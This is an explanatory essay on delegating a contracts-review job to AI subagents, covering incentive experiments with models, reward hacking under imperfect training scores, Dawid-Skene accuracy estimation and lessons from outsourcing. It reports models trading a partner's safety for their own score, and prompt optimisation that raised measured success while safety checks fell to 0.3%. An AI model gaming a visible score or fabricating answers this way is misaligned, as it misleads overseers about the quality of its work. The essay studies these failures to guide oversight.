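Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested how models respond when they are scored. An agent could earn 0.35 points by answering its own question, or give that up and pay a fee to discover a danger facing its partner. In one version, the partner followed a script, and checking always secured a team reward of 1 point, of which the agent received a stated share. Checking always benefited the pair as a whole. But with a fee of 0.10, the agent gave up 0.45 points by checking, so it came out ahead only if its share was above 45%.

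GPT-5.6 Sol behaved much like the miner. It never checked when checking would lower its score by 0.05 points and always checked when checking would raise it by 0.05. Claude Fable 5 checked in 97.9% of the decisions where checking lowered its own score, and Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 46.3%, although both models understood the payoffs perfectly. Some of their explanations prioritized keeping the partner safe.

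Fable 5 was less generous in the full game, where another model replaced the scripted partner. It checked 55.6% of the time when checking was free and never when the fee was 0.40. A model's willingness to do costly work for others therefore depends on the setting, so one test can't show that it is a fixed trait.

The points in these experiments were numbers in a prompt, so the results show that a model may follow an incentive in its instructions, but not that it has one without them. For the contracts job, the practical lesson is to keep bad incentives, such as praise for finishing quickly, out of the brief.

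When another firm supplies the agent, its financial interests compete with the customer's, so the economics of outsourcing applies in its ordinary form. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) analyses a supplier that chooses which model to use and how many tokens to spend, while the customer sees only the output. If the customer pays for computation, the supplier has little reason to economise, and the tokens it bills may not improve the work. If pay instead rises with the quality of the result, the supplier's best choice of model changes once the reward passes a certain threshold.

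### If the fault lies in training or ability

Training can distort a model's behaviour as a badly designed bonus distorts a worker's, even if the trained model has no desires. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (Wang and Huang, 2026) adapts Holmstrom and Milgrom's model to this case. In their version, the principal cares about several qualities of the work, but the training score covers only some of them. Each quality has a true importance *w*, and each measured quality has a weight *r* in the score. The parameter λ is how far the score shapes behaviour, on a scale from 0 to 1. The trained model acts as if a measured quality had the weight λ*r* + (1 − λ)*w* and an unmeasured one only (1 − λ)*w*.

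In the contracts job, the two qualities might be filling in every row and looking for appendices. Suppose they matter equally, training scored only the first, both *w* and *r* are 1, and λ is 0.5. The weights are then 1 and 0.5. If the benefit grows with the square root of effort, an even split is best for the principal, but the model puts 80% of its effort into filling in rows and 20% into looking for appendices.

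Wang and Huang prove that some distortion of this kind is unavoidable under their assumptions, which include a λ above zero, but they don't prove how large it is. If λ were 0.05 in the same example, the split would be about 53% to 47%, which might not matter. Developers could therefore still make the distortion small, even though Wang and Huang say the problem is not a "correctable bug".

In one of Malenfant's experiments, software rewrote the prompts of Muse Spark 1.1, a Meta model, to optimise a measured result, the model's score in the full game. Team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while checking fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The new prompts relied on the unsafe option always having the highest visible value in the game. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant removed that pattern and to zero when he reversed it.

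An orchestrator can create the same effect without any training. Suppose a contract has no notice period, and a subagent invents one 10% of the time and correctly reports "unresolved" otherwise. If the orchestrator reruns the contract whenever it gets "unresolved", up to five runs in total, it will end with an invented answer 41% of the time. This happens without any incentive for the subagents to invent an answer, because the orchestrator reruns the task after a correct report and stops at the first invented one.

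Rewards can't fix a lack of ability, because a bonus only motivates workers to use the ability they already have. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) points out that principal-agent models can represent such limits as the costs of actions. This works mathematically, but no payment will enable a subagent to read an appendix that is missing from its folder.

Bonuses, deposits and threats of dismissal lose most of their purpose when a subagent's errors come from its training or limited ability. It still makes sense to test workers before relying on them, inspect their work, and measure more than the number of completed rows. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, which may help if training has taught a model to favour whatever is visible. For example, one subagent could record dates while another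 looks only for unusual clauses.

Separating the work from the checking is useful whether problems are hidden deliberately or arise by mistake. Barings Bank collapsed in 1995 after Nick Leeson, who controlled both trading and the office that recorded the trades, hid his losses. Spinellis (2026) notes in *Barings, Boeing, and Bots* that the inquiry faulted management for failing to separate these duties. A separate record would also have exposed an honest mistake.

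### How crowd-work projects estimate accuracy

A crowd-work project can hide tasks with known answers among the ordinary ones and keep only the workers who do well on them. If it requires at least nine right answers out of ten, a worker who is right 95% of the time has a 91% chance of passing, and one who is right 70% of the time has a 15% chance. Ten test tasks add little work if the worker goes on to do 500.

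The project can also give each task to several people and take the majority answer, but this gives a careless worker as much influence as a careful one. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) describes a way to estimate each person's error rates without knowing the true answers. Dawid and Skene developed it for patient records, where several observers may record the same fact differently.

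The method starts with a guess, usually the majority answers, and repeats two steps. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) sets them out for several language models:

1. Use the current estimates of each worker's accuracy to calculate how likely each possible answer is for each item.
2. Use those probabilities to estimate each worker's accuracy again, along with how common each answer is.

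Suppose three people, Ana, Ben and Carla, read 100 contracts and record whether each renews automatically. About half of the contracts do, and each person is equally likely to get either kind of contract wrong. All three agree on 47 contracts. Ana disagrees with the other two on 11, Ben on 21 and Carla on 21.

If the majority is always right, Ana's accuracy is 89%, and Ben's and Carla's are each 79%. Ana disagrees with both of them on 11 contracts. For each of these, the chance that she is right and they are both wrong is 0.89 × 0.21 × 0.21, or 0.039. The chance that she is wrong and they are both right is 0.11 × 0.79 × 0.79, or 0.069. One of these must have happened, so the chance that Ana is right is 0.039/(0.039 + 0.069), or 36%. The 11 contracts now count partly against Ana and partly against Ben and Carla. This changes the accuracy estimates, and the calculation is repeated with the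 new ones.

| Round | Ana's accuracy | Ben and Carla's accuracy | Chance that Ana is right when she stands alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 79% | 36% |
| 2 | 88% | 75% | 46% |
| 3 | 88% | 73% | 50% |
| Final | 95% | 70% | 78% |

The final answers follow Ana on the 11 disputed contracts. If the three readers make independent errors at the estimated rates, about 95 of the answers will be right, compared with 89 for a majority vote. The method can identify Ana as the best reader because she agrees with each of the others on 68 contracts, while they agree with each other on only 58. The procedure takes many more rounds after the third to finish, and Dawid and Skene call it "slow but sure".

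The full method estimates a separate rate for each kind of mistake, so it can identify someone who often overlooks automatic renewal but rarely reports it when it is absent. In a simulation, *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) found that the method recovered six to seven percentage points more of the true labels than majority voting, with three, five or seven votes per item. The advantage fell to 3.0 to 3.5 points when the simulation left out deliberately bad annotators. The simulated annotators voted independently, which suits the method.

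Agreement alone can't show whether people are usually right or usually wrong. The answers on the 100 contracts would fit equally well if Ana were right only 5% of the time and the other two 30%, because this reverses which answers count as correct. Starting from the majority assumes that people are usually right. Known answers are a firmer basis, and *VGGSounder* (2025), which labelled sounds and images in videos, combined them with agreement. It fixed the answers for a trusted subset and used each annotator's mistakes there as the starting point for the rest.

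The method also assumes that every item has one true answer. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied it to two datasets in which people disagreed. The method assigned more than 99% confidence to a single label for 92% of the items in one dataset and 98% in the other. If lawyers reasonably differ about whether a liability clause is "unusual", the method would be similarly overconfident.

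### When the workers are copies

A subagent ends before anyone can learn much about it. Ten test contracts would take up half of subagent 12's batch, and its score wouldn't help the orchestrator choose who reads the next batch. But subagents that run the same model with the same brief are close to being one worker who has read all 1,000 contracts. Hiding one contract with a known answer in each batch therefore gives the orchestrator 50 tests of that model on that task, whereas giving one test to each of 50 crowd workers would tell it almost nothing about each person.

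Each accuracy estimate applies to one combination of model, brief and type of task. In the contracts job, for example, accuracy on renewal dates would be a poor guide to accuracy on notice periods. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used Dawid and Skene's method this way, with two language models as the annotators and separate runs for two kinds of label. It started from 400 human-labelled examples, which matter because the rate at which two annotators agree doesn't show which one is more accurate.

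Pooling results this way can mask one subagent that misreads its brief, so the orchestrator should still check each batch's hidden answer separately. The average also goes out of date when the supplier changes the model, which Spinellis warns can happen without notice.

Shared errors are the bigger problem. Suppose Ana still has 95% accuracy, but Ben and Carla are now copies of one model that always give the same answer and are right 70% of the time. Ana agrees with them on about 68 contracts, and they agree with each other on all 100. The method now estimates their accuracy at 100% and hers at 68%. It adopts all their answers, so 30 of the 100 are wrong. Using only Ana's answers would have left five wrong.

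*Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) constructs a similar case with three model annotators, two of which share mistakes. The method gets the opposite of the right answer because it counts their agreement as two separate pieces of evidence. An orchestrator that uses the method should count all copies of a model as one worker and include questions with known answers to expose mistakes that different models share.

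Using different models may add less variety than using different people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Averaging three forecasters whose errors correlate at 0.77 reduces random error about as much as averaging 1.2 independent ones, compared with about 2.1 at a correlation of 0.2. The comparison with people is rough because the human range comes from other questions. Reading a contract also leaves less room for shared misjudgement than predicting the future does.

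### Easier than managing people, and harder

The company can rerun a contract without asking anyone to redo the work or arguing over who pays. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI & Humans*, describe a Microsoft system in which up to five teams of agents raced to finish the same task. Five teams typically finished about twice as fast as one for about twice the computing cost, an arrangement few buyers would have with five contracting firms.

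A new subagent also doesn't remember earlier tests, as a person might, so the company can compare an old brief with a new one on the same 150 contracts. If a batch goes wrong, the company also has the full transcript, whereas a contracting firm might hand over only the table.

Dismissing a poor worker is less useful with subagents than with people. A company that finds one careless temporary worker can replace that person and keep the others. Replacing a subagent with another copy of the same model removes an unlucky run but keeps any weakness in the model. To remove the weakness, the company has to change the brief or the model, and either change affects all the subagents.

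Unlike temporary staff, subagents don't learn on the job or tell one another what they have found, so someone has to add those findings to the next brief. Schneier and Sanders find that advice on running agent teams otherwise reads much like a manual for managers.

Human workers sometimes object to bad instructions, and this is the hardest safeguard to replace when delegating to subagents. A temporary worker told to record notice "in days" might ask whether that means calendar or working days, and one told to cancel a contract might mention that nobody else supplies the part. Tomašev and colleagues use two ideas from human organisations to explain why agents may stay silent. An authority gradient is a difference in rank or experience that discourages people from speaking up, as with a junior pilot and a captain. The zone of indifference is the range of instructions that someone carries out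 without thinking about them. Current models tend to comply with anything that doesn't trigger a safety rule, so a bad instruction can pass unchallenged from principal to orchestrator to subagent.

Fable 5's willingness to give something up for its partner's safety suggests that some models can act on a concern that isn't their own. The orchestrator is more likely to learn of such concerns if it asks each trial subagent which instruction seems wrong or unclear. Some subagents will invent objections just to have an answer, but six trial batches produce only six replies to read.

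### Jobs that are hard to delegate to anyone

Delegating work can be hard even when the worker is capable. In *Useful Outsourcing Is Hard*, Gwern suggests that people who can't find a use for AI imagine emailing the task to a capable person with amnesia who works for free. If that wouldn't save any time, a lack of machine intelligence can't be the reason. The person may need years of background that nobody has written down, and explaining it could take longer than doing the work.

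His own example is a short essay on why cats bite during petting. He valued the essay at about $100 and the language models' contribution at less than 5% of that. He thought the models of the time, including Claude 3.5 and o1-preview, could probably have written it if given his notes, his earlier essays and a way to put the text in the right place on his website. Those models are long out of date, but a better model still needs the notes.

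The contracts job passes Gwern's test because a stranger could do it from a one-page brief. It also needs to be big enough to justify the setup time. If writing the brief, running a trial and settling the questions takes five hours, the purchasing manager could read 30 contracts in that time at ten minutes each. If there are fewer than 30, she should read them herself. Deciding which suppliers to keep is harder to hand over, since much of what she knows about them may never have been written down.

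### Keeping the knowledge to specify and inspect

A company that delegates a job for long enough may forget how to judge the work. Spinellis gives the example of Boeing's 787 Dreamliner. Boeing had suppliers around the world build major sections and expected them to deliver completed assemblies. The programme ran nearly three years late and billions of dollars over budget. According to Spinellis, the arrangement made the parts harder to fit together and weakened Boeing's ability to see problems and fix them at their source.

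Boeing acknowledged that it had combined too much outsourcing with too many other innovations, so outsourcing doesn't account for the whole delay. Building aircraft is also far harder to coordinate than filling in a table. The part that applies here is Spinellis's advice to keep enough expertise in-house to specify the work, integrate the results, judge their quality and replace the supplier.

The purchasing department has that expertise now. Its staff have read contracts, so they know that notice periods can be in appendices. After five years of using subagents, the people who know this may have left, and their replacements may never have opened a contract except to confirm a date. They would leave the warning about appendices out of the brief and approve rows that took the notice period from the main clause. Good scores on old test contracts wouldn't reveal that suppliers had begun using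 a new kind of clause.

The random inspection can help prevent this if newer staff do part of it. Each year they could read a few dozen contracts in full and write down their own answers before looking at the table. An experienced colleague would then resolve any differences with them. The company would spend most of this time on inspection anyway.
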